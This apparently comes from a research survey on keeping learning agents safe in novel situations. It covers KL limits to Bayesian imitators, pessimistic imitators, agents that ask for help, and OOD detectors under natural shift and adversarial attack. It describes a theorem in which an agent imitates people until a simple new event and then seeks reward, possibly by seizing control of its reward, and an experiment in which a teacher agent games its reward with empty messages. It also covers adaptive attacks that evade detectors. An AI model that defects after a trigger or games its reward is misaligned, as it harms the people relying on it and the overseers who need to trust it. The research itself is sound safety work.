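A more practical way to stop an agent from doing strange things is to train it for reward while limiting its KL divergence from a model that imitates people. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen and colleagues prove that this limit can fail when the imitator is a good Bayesian predictor. The imitator in their theorem uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable policy the people might be following and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry out this idealised form of prediction exactly.

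The proof builds a strange hypothesis from each ordinary one:

1. Take any hypothesis $\nu$ about how the people behave, and any simple event $E$ that has not happened yet.
2. Define $\nu'$ as "behave like $\nu$ until $E$ happens, then do whatever earns nearly the maximum reward".
3. The program for $\nu'$ is only slightly longer than the one for $\nu$. Call the extra length $\Delta$ bits. The imitator then gives $\nu'$ at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of $\nu$.
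4. The two hypotheses make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so $\nu'$ keeps its share of the weight however much the imitator observes.
5. Once $E$ has happened, the imitator gives nearly optimal reward-seeking at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of its probability. An agent that then switches to this behaviour has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about $\Delta$ bits.

The extra length $\Delta$ covers a description of the reward, a description of the event, a number that the search for a good policy needs as input, and a small constant for the search itself. It does not depend on how long the agent keeps acting. If $\Delta$ were 100 bits and the agent acted for another million steps, the average would be 0.0001 bits per step. A limit on the divergence per step would barely restrict this, and a limit on the total would have to be below 100 bits to be sure of preventing it.

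An agent could therefore imitate people faithfully, adding nothing to its KL divergence, until something simple and unprecedented happens, and then pursue reward in ways that no person would. Cohen and colleagues are particularly concerned about agents that could get the maximum reward by taking control of how people provide it. The theorem shows that the KL limit permits such a policy, but not that training would find it.

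More data about people helps surprisingly little. As the record gets longer, the simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex, which raises the penalty for waiting for it. But its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so even an enormous increase in data may add almost nothing to it. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

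The hypothesis $\nu'$ has nearly the same structure as $\mu_E$ in the precedent theorem. Both describe a change after an event that has not happened, so past data cannot refute either one. The outcomes differ because the pessimistic agent plans for the worst model it keeps, so one model that predicts a bad outcome can stop it from acting. A Bayesian imitator averages over its hypotheses, so a permissive hypothesis raises the probability it assigns to an action that the people it imitates would never take. A reward-seeking agent can exploit that higher probability.

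### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also looked for signs of the problem in a real language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in conversations with a student. The base model of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model from 2023, wrote the student's replies and was also the imitator that the agent had to stay close to. The agent got more reward when another program rated the student's replies as more positive. Each conversation was 256 tokens long, with a total KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits).

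The agent, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages. The student tended to send empty replies, which the rating program scored as neutral, so the agent earned a dependable reward of 0.5 per reply. The agent used most of its budget near the start to establish a pattern of silence. The imitator then continued the pattern, so staying silent used very little more of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into each conversation.

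When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the untrained base model over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. Lengthening conversations without raising the total divergence budget left empty messages about as frequent at 10 nats and made them more frequent at 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should consider the total divergence rather than the average per token.

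Ten nats corresponds to a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student talking about a worry. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but was more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the imitator learned to predict.

They acknowledge that the experiment did not confirm the theorem's premise that nearly optimal policies are simple. Silence was simple, but not because it was the best way to earn reward. They considered both the model and the training too weak to show the predicted failure in full, and the result was bad but not catastrophic. They also note that the experiment did not test whether an agent would wait for an unprecedented event, because the agent changed its behaviour early in the conversation.

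### Replacing the average with the minimum

Cohen and colleagues propose using the pessimistic imitator introduced in Cohen et al. (2022). It keeps the most plausible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person for help.

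For example, suppose that on a familiar road one model predicts that the driver will turn left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, while another gives 0.5 to each. The minimums are 0.5 and 0.4, so the imitator asks for help the remaining 10% of the time. On an unfamiliar road, the first model gives 0.9 to left and the second gives 0.9 to right. Both minimums are then 0.1, so it asks for help 80% of the time. It does not need a separate novelty detector, because disagreement between the models already makes it ask for help more often.

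If the true model of the person is among the models the imitator keeps, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. An agent within a given KL divergence of the imitator is then within the same divergence of the person. If the person would never take some action, the imitator gives it probability zero, and any agent with a finite KL divergence from the imitator never takes it either. The strange hypothesis $\nu'$ can't make an action possible if any plausible model gives that action probability zero.

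This guarantee again assumes realizability, and its bounds are weak. Let $w$ be the initial weight of the true model, $A$ the number of actions, and $\alpha$ the threshold for keeping a model, with smaller values keeping more. The true model stays in the set for ever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking for help at step $t$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \leq \frac{A}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

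With two actions, $w = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.0001$, the right-hand side is about $5 \times 10^{15}$. Requests for help eventually become rarer, but the theorem allows quadrillions of them first.

The imitator did far better than this in a toy simulation by Cohen and colleagues, where it learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients. It started with about half a million models of the person who normally did the job, and the set included the true model by design. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in roughly 12,000 recommendations, and no client quit.

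As of 2024, nobody had a practical way to build such an imitator for language. Cohen and colleagues thought an ensemble of models might be a step toward one, but they were reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. They also accepted that the method may limit how far an agent can surpass people.

### Asking for help when the stakes are high

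Another line of work measures novelty by distance instead of using Bayesian methods. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that receives one input per step and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these chances, which the agent never observes. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of surviving the run minus its own.

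The central assumption is local generalization, meaning that the mentor's advice for one input is nearly as safe for similar inputs. If $\mu(x, y)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action $y$ on input $x$, and $m(x)$ is the mentor's action, then for some constant $L$

$$|\mu(x, m(x)) - \mu(x, m(x'))| \leq L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe and inputs are drawn at random from the interval between 0 and 1. Suppose the interval is divided into 10,000 equal sections, a coin toss decides which of two actions is right in each, and $L = 1$. Each wrong action then adds a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the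 right action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, so over a million steps it acts wrongly about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The agent needs some structure that lets it learn about many sections from a few questions. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension or finite VC dimension. The VC assumption also requires "smooth" inputs, meaning that no set of inputs is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under a uniform distribution, which limits the density ratio to $W = 1/\sigma$.

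The algorithm combines a standard learning method with a distance check. The learning method predicts the mentor's action and occasionally asks the mentor at random to improve its predictions, which keeps mistakes infrequent. The distance check makes the algorithm also ask whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended the predicted action, which limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

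Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent with $n$-dimensional inputs has a total regret of about $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ over $T$ steps and asks about $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ questions. Over a million steps in one dimension, that is a 1% extra risk of catastrophe and 100,000 questions. In ten dimensions, the figures are 52% and 720,000. Reducing the extra risk to 1% in ten dimensions would take about $10^{42}$ steps.

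The inputs may depend on the agent's earlier actions, but the regret compares the agent and the mentor on the inputs that the agent met. An agent that has driven into a swamp is therefore judged against what the mentor would do in the swamp, even though the mentor might never have gone there.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) closes this gap by letting the agent and the mentor start from the same place, follow their own paths, and collect their own rewards. The simplest example of the danger is a choice between two doors, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. An agent can't safely learn which is which by trying them, but a mentor can tell it.

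The proof uses the fact that the agent never sees how dangerous its actions are. The agent behaves the same way whatever the dangers are, so the guarantee against catastrophe holds for every possible pattern of danger at once. Under one such pattern, it is a catastrophe to reach states that the mentor's action would have avoided. An agent that is safe under all patterns must therefore end up in nearly the same kinds of states as the mentor.

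If the earlier kind of regret is at most $R$, the total shortfall in reward is at most $(T+1)R$, where $T$ is the number of steps. The final rates for both the shortfall and the number of questions are about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. For a million steps, this expression is about 32,000 in one dimension and 530,000 in ten.

The theorem requires local generalization to hold for the effects of actions as well. In the smooth case, it also requires the world to be random enough that no action can steer the agent precisely into a rare set of states.

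Above all, the agent has to measure distances between states perfectly, and those distances have to reflect danger. For example, if the risk of cancer jumped once a spot on an X-ray exceeded 3 mm, spots of 3.0 and 3.1 mm would have to count as far apart. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which they call a major open problem. The theorem shows what would be possible with a good detector but doesn't explain how to build one.

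### Abstaining without help

A mentor may be unavailable or too expensive. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has no mentor and can only commit to a fixed policy or abstain. Abstaining always earns zero, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for committing changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between inputs. The policy works at the origin, which represents a completely familiar input, and distance from the origin measures novelty. When the agent abstains, it doesn't learn what committing would have earned.

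Some caution is provably necessary. If the average distance of an input from the origin is infinite, an agent that always commits on its first step can have an infinite expected loss. Many standard algorithms have this flaw because they begin by trying every action once. But if every input is very far from the origin, a cautious agent has no safe way to find out whether committing would be beneficial, and it might miss a benefit at every step.

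Their algorithm draws a trusted region around the origin and abstains outside it. Inside, it divides the region into small cubes and commits in each one until the results show that committing there does harm. The radius of the region is $\ln T$, so an agent with a longer future can afford larger losses while it learns. The total regret grows at most in proportion to

$$T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T \cdot \Pr(\text{input outside the region}).$$

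For any fixed distribution of inputs, the average regret per step therefore goes to zero, but slowly. Over a million steps in one dimension, the first term of the bound is about 1.9 million, ignoring constants. An agent that always abstained would lose at most one million, so the guarantee has no practical value over that many steps.

Liaw and Plaut assume that every input is an independent draw from the same distribution, so committing cannot change what the agent faces next, although it can still be disastrous. They leave inputs that drift or depend on the past to future work. They also acknowledge that no loss in their model is irreparable, since an agent with a long enough future could make up for it.

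### Novelty that the agent brings about

The results give different answers about what happens when the agent itself creates the unfamiliar situation.

| Result | Can actions change later inputs? | What has to hold | Guarantee about novelty the agent causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | Yes | The true world is among the agent's models, which can also describe the event | The agent probably never causes the event first |
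| Cohen and colleagues (2024), KL limit to a Bayesian imitator | Yes | The total KL limit is very tight | Little or none after a simple new event |
| Cohen and colleagues (2022), pessimistic imitator | Yes | The true model of the person stays in the set | A KL limit to the imitator is at least as strict as one to the person |
| Plaut and colleagues (2024) | Yes, but the mentor is judged on the same inputs | Accurate distances and a learnable mentor | Little extra risk in the situations the agent reaches |
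| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | Yes | The same, and similar states respond similarly to the mentor's advice | Little average loss, including from reaching worse states |
| Liaw and Plaut | No | Accurate distances and independent inputs | None |

A better novelty detector would most directly help the distance-based methods. A natural-shift benchmark can test whether a detector assigns a large distance between a snowy road and a dry one. But the theorems require accurate distances in every state the agent reaches, including states that exist only because of its earlier actions.

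The agents in the two ask-for-help papers also learn only from the mentor's actions, not from rewards. They may happen to reach a state where the distance measure is wrong, but they gain nothing by looking for one, whereas an agent trained to maximize reward might. The pessimistic agent is the only one in the table that acts on its own, maximizes reward, and has a guarantee for unprecedented events, but nobody can compute what it would do in a realistic world.

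## The same image detectors under natural shift and under attack

Image classifiers allow a direct comparison of natural and adversarial shift because researchers have run many of the same detectors on both. Most of these detectors are "post-hoc", which means they work with a trained classifier without retraining it. The simplest, from 2017, flags an image if the classifier's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any class, is low. Others use the network's features, the intermediate numbers it computes from an image, and flag images whose features are unlike those of the training images.

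### Scores on natural benchmarks

The familiar images in these tests usually come from ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The novel images show things outside those classes. OpenOOD, the standard test suite, has "near" sets, whose novel images look much like the familiar ones, and "far" sets, whose novel images look different. Some older sets accidentally include pictures of familiar classes, so a detector that correctly accepts them is scored as wrong. Every image in two newer sets, NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, was inspected to prevent this.

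The table below gives miss rates at a 5% false-alarm rate. The first two columns come from *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which compares detectors on the Swin-T network. The third comes from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), which ran 21 detectors on a stronger network, EVA02-L.

| Test set | Confidence baseline, Swin-T | New Vendi method, Swin-T | Best of 21 detectors, EVA02-L |
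|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 80.9% | 70.0% | 33.1% |
| NINCO | 61.2% | 41.9% | 16.9% |
| Textures | 60.9% | 42.9% | 21.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 49.3% | 25.7% | 5.8% |
| iNaturalist | 37.3% | 15.2% | 1.2% |
| Average | 57.9% | 39.2% | 15.6% |

A better detector on the same network lowered the average miss rate by about 19 points. Moving to the stronger network lowered it by about another 24 points. The second comparison favors the stronger network, because the last column uses whichever detector did best on each set.

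Some gains disappear when the network changes. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) described the detector SCALE as state of the art. On the Swin-T network, SCALE missed 85.4% of novel images, far more than the 2017 baseline. A related detector, ASH, missed 94.8%, almost the same as the 95% that flagging 5% of all images at random would miss.

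One classifier's advantage over another can also vanish when the same kind of shift becomes only slightly stronger, according to *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023). *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten methods for predicting how well a model will do on unfamiliar data, using 1,444 models and 29 test sets. The methods worked for some shifts, such as artificial blur and noise, but not for every complex shift in real photographs. A good score under one natural shift is therefore limited evidence even about other natural shifts.

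### Photographs selected for being hard

ImageNet-O lies between natural and selected shift. It contains 2,000 real photographs of things outside the 1,000 classes, chosen because an older network, ResNet-50, confidently put them in a familiar class. If such a filter keeps one candidate in 50, the density ratio $W$ is 50.

The filter hardly seems to matter for a newer network. With EVA02-L, the best detector misses 18.0% of ImageNet-O and 18.8% of ImageNet-OOD, which was drawn from the same larger collection but without that filter.

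*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern in ImageNet-A, a companion set of familiar objects that ResNet-50 had misclassified. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 did little better than chance on it. Among more accurate networks, each extra point of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. A set selected against one network mostly tests for that network's mistakes, whereas an adaptive attacker would select new images for each new network.

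Rozumnyi and colleagues built a harder set from ImageNet test images that people had mislabelled. One such image shows a Denison barb, a small fish, but is labelled as an electric ray. The researchers checked 2,597 suspicious images and kept 655 that clearly show something outside the 1,000 classes. These images are also a selected sample, because people had once accepted them as members of those classes.

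The best detector on EVA02-L misses 65.0% of the 655 images, nearly four times its miss rate on NINCO. The sampling error is less than four points either way. Submitting two or three of these photographs unchanged would probably be enough for the test set attack that Gilmer and colleagues described.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images to words. Such a model can flag an image as novel if the image matches the name of something outside the 1,000 classes better than it matches any class name. The best miss rate was about 51% when a language model suggested the names and 6% when the researchers supplied the correct names of the novel objects. The model's features evidently contain most of the information needed to detect them, but somebody has to guess what kinds of novelty to expect, which a detector for unknown unknowns is supposed to make unnecessary.

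### Attacks on the classifier

Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 post-hoc detectors from OpenOOD on attacked images. They altered ordinary test images so that the classifier usually gave a wrong answer, then measured how well each detector told the altered images from the originals.

The tests used four standard attacks. Two of them can change each pixel only slightly, one in a single step and the other in many small steps. The third finds a minimal change to the image that alters the predicted class. The fourth changes only a patch of the image, but can change it by any amount. Against a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet-1k, the attacks succeeded between 93% and 100% of the time. The table gives the AUROC of five of the detectors in that test.

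| Detector | Many steps | One step | Smallest change | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence (2017) | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| SCALE (2024) | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Nearest neighbours (2022) | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Mahalanobis (2018) | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Relative Mahalanobis (2021) | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

Under the many-step attack, 12 of the 16 detectors had an AUROC below 0.06, meaning they nearly always scored attacked images as more familiar than ordinary ones. This is probably because the attack continues after the classifier's answer has changed, until the classifier is very confident in a wrong answer. Detectors that rely on that confidence then score the image as exceptionally familiar.

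A detector could in principle exploit this by also flagging images that look too familiar, but an attacker can respond by stopping the attack earlier. The attack that makes the smallest change does roughly that, and no detector in the table scores above 0.65 against it.

Only the two Mahalanobis detectors kept some robustness. They measure how far an image's features $z$ lie from the average features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$, and count a deviation as larger in directions where the training images vary little. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes that variation, the squared distance is

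$$(z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c).$$

The relative version subtracts the image's distance to the average of all the training data. Even these two detectors perform unevenly across attacks. The original catches almost everything from the many-step attack but performs close to chance against the single-step one, while the relative version performs close to chance against patches.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag attacked images. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises earlier work for treating them as novel, since an altered photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat. Lorenz and colleagues count flagging them as a success. If the purpose is to know when not to trust the classifier, a flag is correct when the attack has changed the classifier's answer, but a false alarm when the classifier still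 labels the image a cat.

### Attackers who take the detector into account

The attacks in Lorenz and colleagues' test targeted only the classifier, not the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) had already found that whether an attack also targets the detector can determine the result. They examined ten detectors of attacked images, from seven then-recent papers, and considered three attackers: one who does not know that a detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how it works but not its learned parameters.

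Even against the ignorant attacker, six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their inventors believed. All ten failed against the fully informed attacker. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

One of the ten detectors was trained to classify attacked images as an extra class. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone who didn't know about it. An attacker who did know about it succeeded every time, and only had to change the images about 10% more than without the detector. On small colour photographs, the detector had to raise false alarms on 40% of ordinary images to catch 70% of attacks, even when the attacker didn't know about it.

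Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of testing for novelty detectors, with strong standard attacks at the first level and adaptive attackers at the last. They include the last level for completeness but do not believe withstanding adaptive attackers is the ultimate goal for these detectors.

That view is reasonable for a detector meant to catch accidents. A hospital that buys a new scanner needs to know whether its classifier works on the new images, and nobody is adjusting the scanner to fool it. But someone attacking a classifier has good reason to find out about its detector too. Passing the first level is therefore much weaker evidence than failing it, as with the detector that caught 98.5% of ignorant attacks.

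Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, attacked the detectors' own scores. Their classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and they tested it with six sets of novel images. One attack altered novel images so that the detectors would score them as familiar. The confidence baseline missed 92.6% of novel images when the attack could change each pixel by up to 2/255 of its full range, and 99.99% when the limit was 8/255.

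They also tested a defence called ROSS, which adds random noise to an image 25 times and takes the median of the 25 scores, so an attacker has to shift most of them. ROSS then raises the familiarity score of images whose scores barely vary, since familiar images tend to have steadier scores. With its best underlying score, ROSS missed 40% of novel images without an attack and 82% under the strongest one. That is a real improvement on the 99.6% missed by the same score without ROSS, but flagging images at random would miss 95%.

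The true figure under attack may be worse, because the main tests targeted the underlying score rather than the complete defence. Stoica and colleagues also attacked the complete defence in a smaller test with five noisy copies, but this attack was slightly weaker. They argue that an attacker can get more precise guidance from the underlying score.

Still, attacks often improve after a defence appears. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of classifiers trained against attack, describes a classifier with a reported accuracy of 52.4% under attack. A standard set of attacks reduced this to 18.5%, and a simple adaptive attack to 7.4%.

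### Why detecting an attack is nearly as hard as resisting it

Detection looks easier than classification, since a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is small. Suppose a classifier with a detector is robust on an image $x$ up to distance $\epsilon$. This means that it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered version within $\epsilon$, either gives the right label or rejects the image. One can then build a classifier that never rejects anything and is right about every alteration of $x$ within $\epsilon/2$:

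1. Take an altered image $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. If the detector accepts it, use the label it gets.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because the detector accepts $x$, which lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$. Any image the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from $x$, so its label must be correct. Likewise, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

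The search would be far too slow to produce a usable classifier, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A claim about a detector at distance $\epsilon$ should therefore be about as surprising as the same claim about a classifier at $\epsilon/2$.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed in 2021. One detector's claimed robust accuracy was 75% at a distance of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at half that distance. The claims were this high mainly because most of the inventors had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks.

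The original Mahalanobis detector is among the 12. Its reported results on CIFAR-10 implied a classifier with at least 81% robust accuracy at a distance where the best classifier had 59%. Its success in Lorenz and colleagues' test therefore probably depended on attackers not trying to evade it.

The theorem applies to altered versions of familiar images and needs a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it does not cover attacks that change a patch. It also does not directly cover novel objects disguised as familiar ones. Detecting those is no easier, though, because the detector must still sort images into "familiar" and "novel" whatever the attacker does to them, which is already a robust classification problem with two classes.

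### What robustness costs on natural images

Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that no change below a stated size can cause an error on a given image. Tramèr compared certified classifiers with certified detectors on CIFAR-10. A classifier with 39% certified accuracy against changes of 4/255 implies that a detector exists with 39% certified accuracy at 8/255, and a practical certified detector had reached 37%.

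A detector built from the classifier in this way would reject or mislabel 61% of ordinary images, because it accepts and correctly labels such an image only if the classifier is robust on it.

Training a classifier on attacked images is the most common uncertified defence. *RobustBench* found that classifiers trained against the usual kind of small pixel changes were less accurate than standard classifiers on ordinary images and worse at detecting natural novelty, as measured with the confidence baseline on three sets of novel images. But classifiers trained against changes measured in a different way detected natural novelty about as well as standard ones, and one model whose training explicitly included worst-case detection of novel inputs did better.

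Changing the amount of noise in ROSS shows part of this trade-off, because more noise makes the detector harder to attack but also obscures the image. The table shows Stoica and colleagues' results for one underlying score, with the attack that disguises novel images set to 8/255.

| Noise | Misses, no attack | Misses under attack | AUROC, no attack | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 32% | 96% | 0.91 | 0.19 |
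| 0.05 | 36% | 85% | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 46% | 88% | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 82% | 84% | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Stoica and colleagues use a noise level of 0.1. A level of 0.05 gives a lower miss rate both with and without an attack, but 0.1 gives a higher AUROC under attack. At 0.25, the detector performs almost equally badly with and without an attack.

A defence can also protect against one attack and make another more effective. An earlier method, PRO, alters each image to lower its familiarity score before classifying it as familiar or novel. In tests on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, this helped against attacks that make familiar images look novel, but it reduced the underlying detector's AUROC from 0.30 to 0.28 against attacks that make novel images look familiar.

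Averages over several attacks can hide such weaknesses. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense*, which trains its detector to resist attacks, reports an average over six conditions, one without an attack and five with different attacks. This is a broader test than using a single attack, but an attacker would choose whichever attack the detector handles worst.

### Whether gains under one shift predict gains under the other

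Taori and colleagues compared natural and adversarial robustness across 204 ImageNet classifiers. More accurate classifiers do better on almost everything, so the researchers first removed the effect of ordinary accuracy. They fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on shifted images from accuracy on the standard test, using classifiers with no special training for robustness. A classifier's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

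$$\rho = \text{accuracy on shifted images} - \beta(\text{accuracy on standard images}).$$

The test of natural shift was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers had collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Among classifiers with special training or extra data, the correlation between robustness to attack and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05. The correlation between robustness to artificial corruptions, such as blur and noise, and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24. A classifier's robustness to attack was therefore almost useless for predicting whether it would beat the trend on new photographs.

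The result depends on which natural shift is tested. On sets of nearly identical video frames, where a single frame can change a classifier's answer, classifiers trained against attack beat the trend by an average of 6.7 points in one test and 4.9 in another. This makes sense because consecutive frames differ only slightly, as an attacked image does from its original. But the training also lowered the classifiers' ordinary accuracy. In the first test, ResNet-50 models trained against attack were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the standard version.

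*RobustBench* found that CIFAR-10 classifiers with higher accuracy under attack also tended to have higher accuracy on natural variations of the test set. This does not necessarily contradict Taori and colleagues, because the classifiers that resisted attacks better were often more accurate on ordinary images too, and *RobustBench* did not control for that.

Classifiers' use of misleading cues, like the sunshine in the tank parable, may be one source of conflict between the two kinds of robustness. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) argues that training against attacks changes how much a classifier relies on such cues, including image backgrounds, and so affects its performance when the cues change.

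All these correlations concern a classifier's accuracy. For detectors, the evidence is a few comparisons with conflicting results. SCALE led on natural benchmarks in 2024 but had an AUROC of 0.00 against the many-step attack. The Mahalanobis detectors, however, were the only ones that partly held up in Lorenz and colleagues' test, and improved versions of them were the best detectors for six of the eight conventional classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tried on their new set.

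Stoica and colleagues combined ROSS with four underlying scores. The two scores with the highest AUROC on unattacked images also ranked first and second, in the same order, under the strongest disguising attack. Raising the noise from 0.025 to 0.1, however, had opposite effects in the two conditions. These results suggest that a better underlying score may help with both natural and adversarial shift, while a change of settings can improve one at the expense of the other, though four scores are too few to establish a general pattern.

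### Detection scores and general capability

Benchmark scores may also rise simply because the underlying models improve. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, calculated the rank correlation across models between general capability and scores on each of several common safety benchmarks. They measured capability by a combined score on a dozen ordinary benchmarks for language models, and by ImageNet accuracy for image classifiers. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability.

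Capability had a 97.9% correlation with performance on ImageNet-A, the set of naturally hard photographs, and a −41.8% correlation with resistance to the many-step attack. Rising capability would therefore have steadily improved results on ImageNet-A but not resistance to the attack.

Ren and colleagues did not cover anomaly detection, the broader field that includes novelty detection, because they thought it lacked well-established benchmarks. They noted that researchers in OOD detection usually compare methods on the same model, which keeps a better model from being mistaken for a better detector. But they warned that such norms tend to weaken once a benchmark becomes popular and using a better model is the easiest way to improve the score.

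Rozumnyi and colleagues report enough data for a rough version of the missing calculation. For each of 16 models, they give ordinary accuracy and the best detector's miss rate on their new set. The rank correlation between accuracy and success at detection is 0.79 among the eight conventional classifiers and 0.90 among the eight models that match images to words. The samples are small, but both values are far above 0.40, the threshold below which Ren and colleagues call a correlation low.

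An improvement closely tied to capability can still be valuable. If a more accurate network misses fewer unfamiliar objects, a self-driving car that uses it is safer in that respect, whatever caused the gain. Ren and colleagues argue that such improvements will probably arrive without special effort, so safety researchers may do more good by working on problems that remain as models grow.

The correlation of −41.8% is weaker evidence than it seems that resistance to attack is one of those problems. It comes from 63 image classifiers that had all been trained to resist attack, and such training often lowers ordinary accuracy. The negative correlation may therefore partly reflect how strongly each developer favoured robustness over accuracy, and it does not directly measure how resistance to attack changes as ordinary classifiers become more capable.

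## Experiments in which an optimizer or an agent produces the shift

In the image tests, researchers deliberately altered pictures to cause errors. A search for high scores or an agent's own movements can also lead to unfamiliar inputs, without anyone attacking the system. Researchers have studied these cases with language models and video games, and have also trained opponents to exploit strong players.

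### Reward models under selection

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. An optimizer searches for answers with high scores. Because the reward model learned from ordinary answers, the highest-scoring ones may be unlike anything in its training data. The bound for best-of-$n$ sampling limits how much likelier any answer can become, but experiments are needed to measure how often selection favours answers that the reward model misjudges.

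In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, because paying people to judge so many answers would have cost too much. They treated this model's "gold" score as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimized answers for the proxy score and checked the results against the gold score.

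They optimized with best-of-$n$ sampling and with reinforcement learning, which gradually changes the language model so that it writes higher-scoring answers. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and set that model's average gold score to zero. The gold score then closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

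The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between proxies. In both formulas, $\alpha$ drives the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. The true reward peaks where its slope is zero, at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$. The gold score peaks at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. It then falls while the proxy score keeps rising, and it has lost its whole gain by $d = 4$, which would take about 24 million answers to reach.

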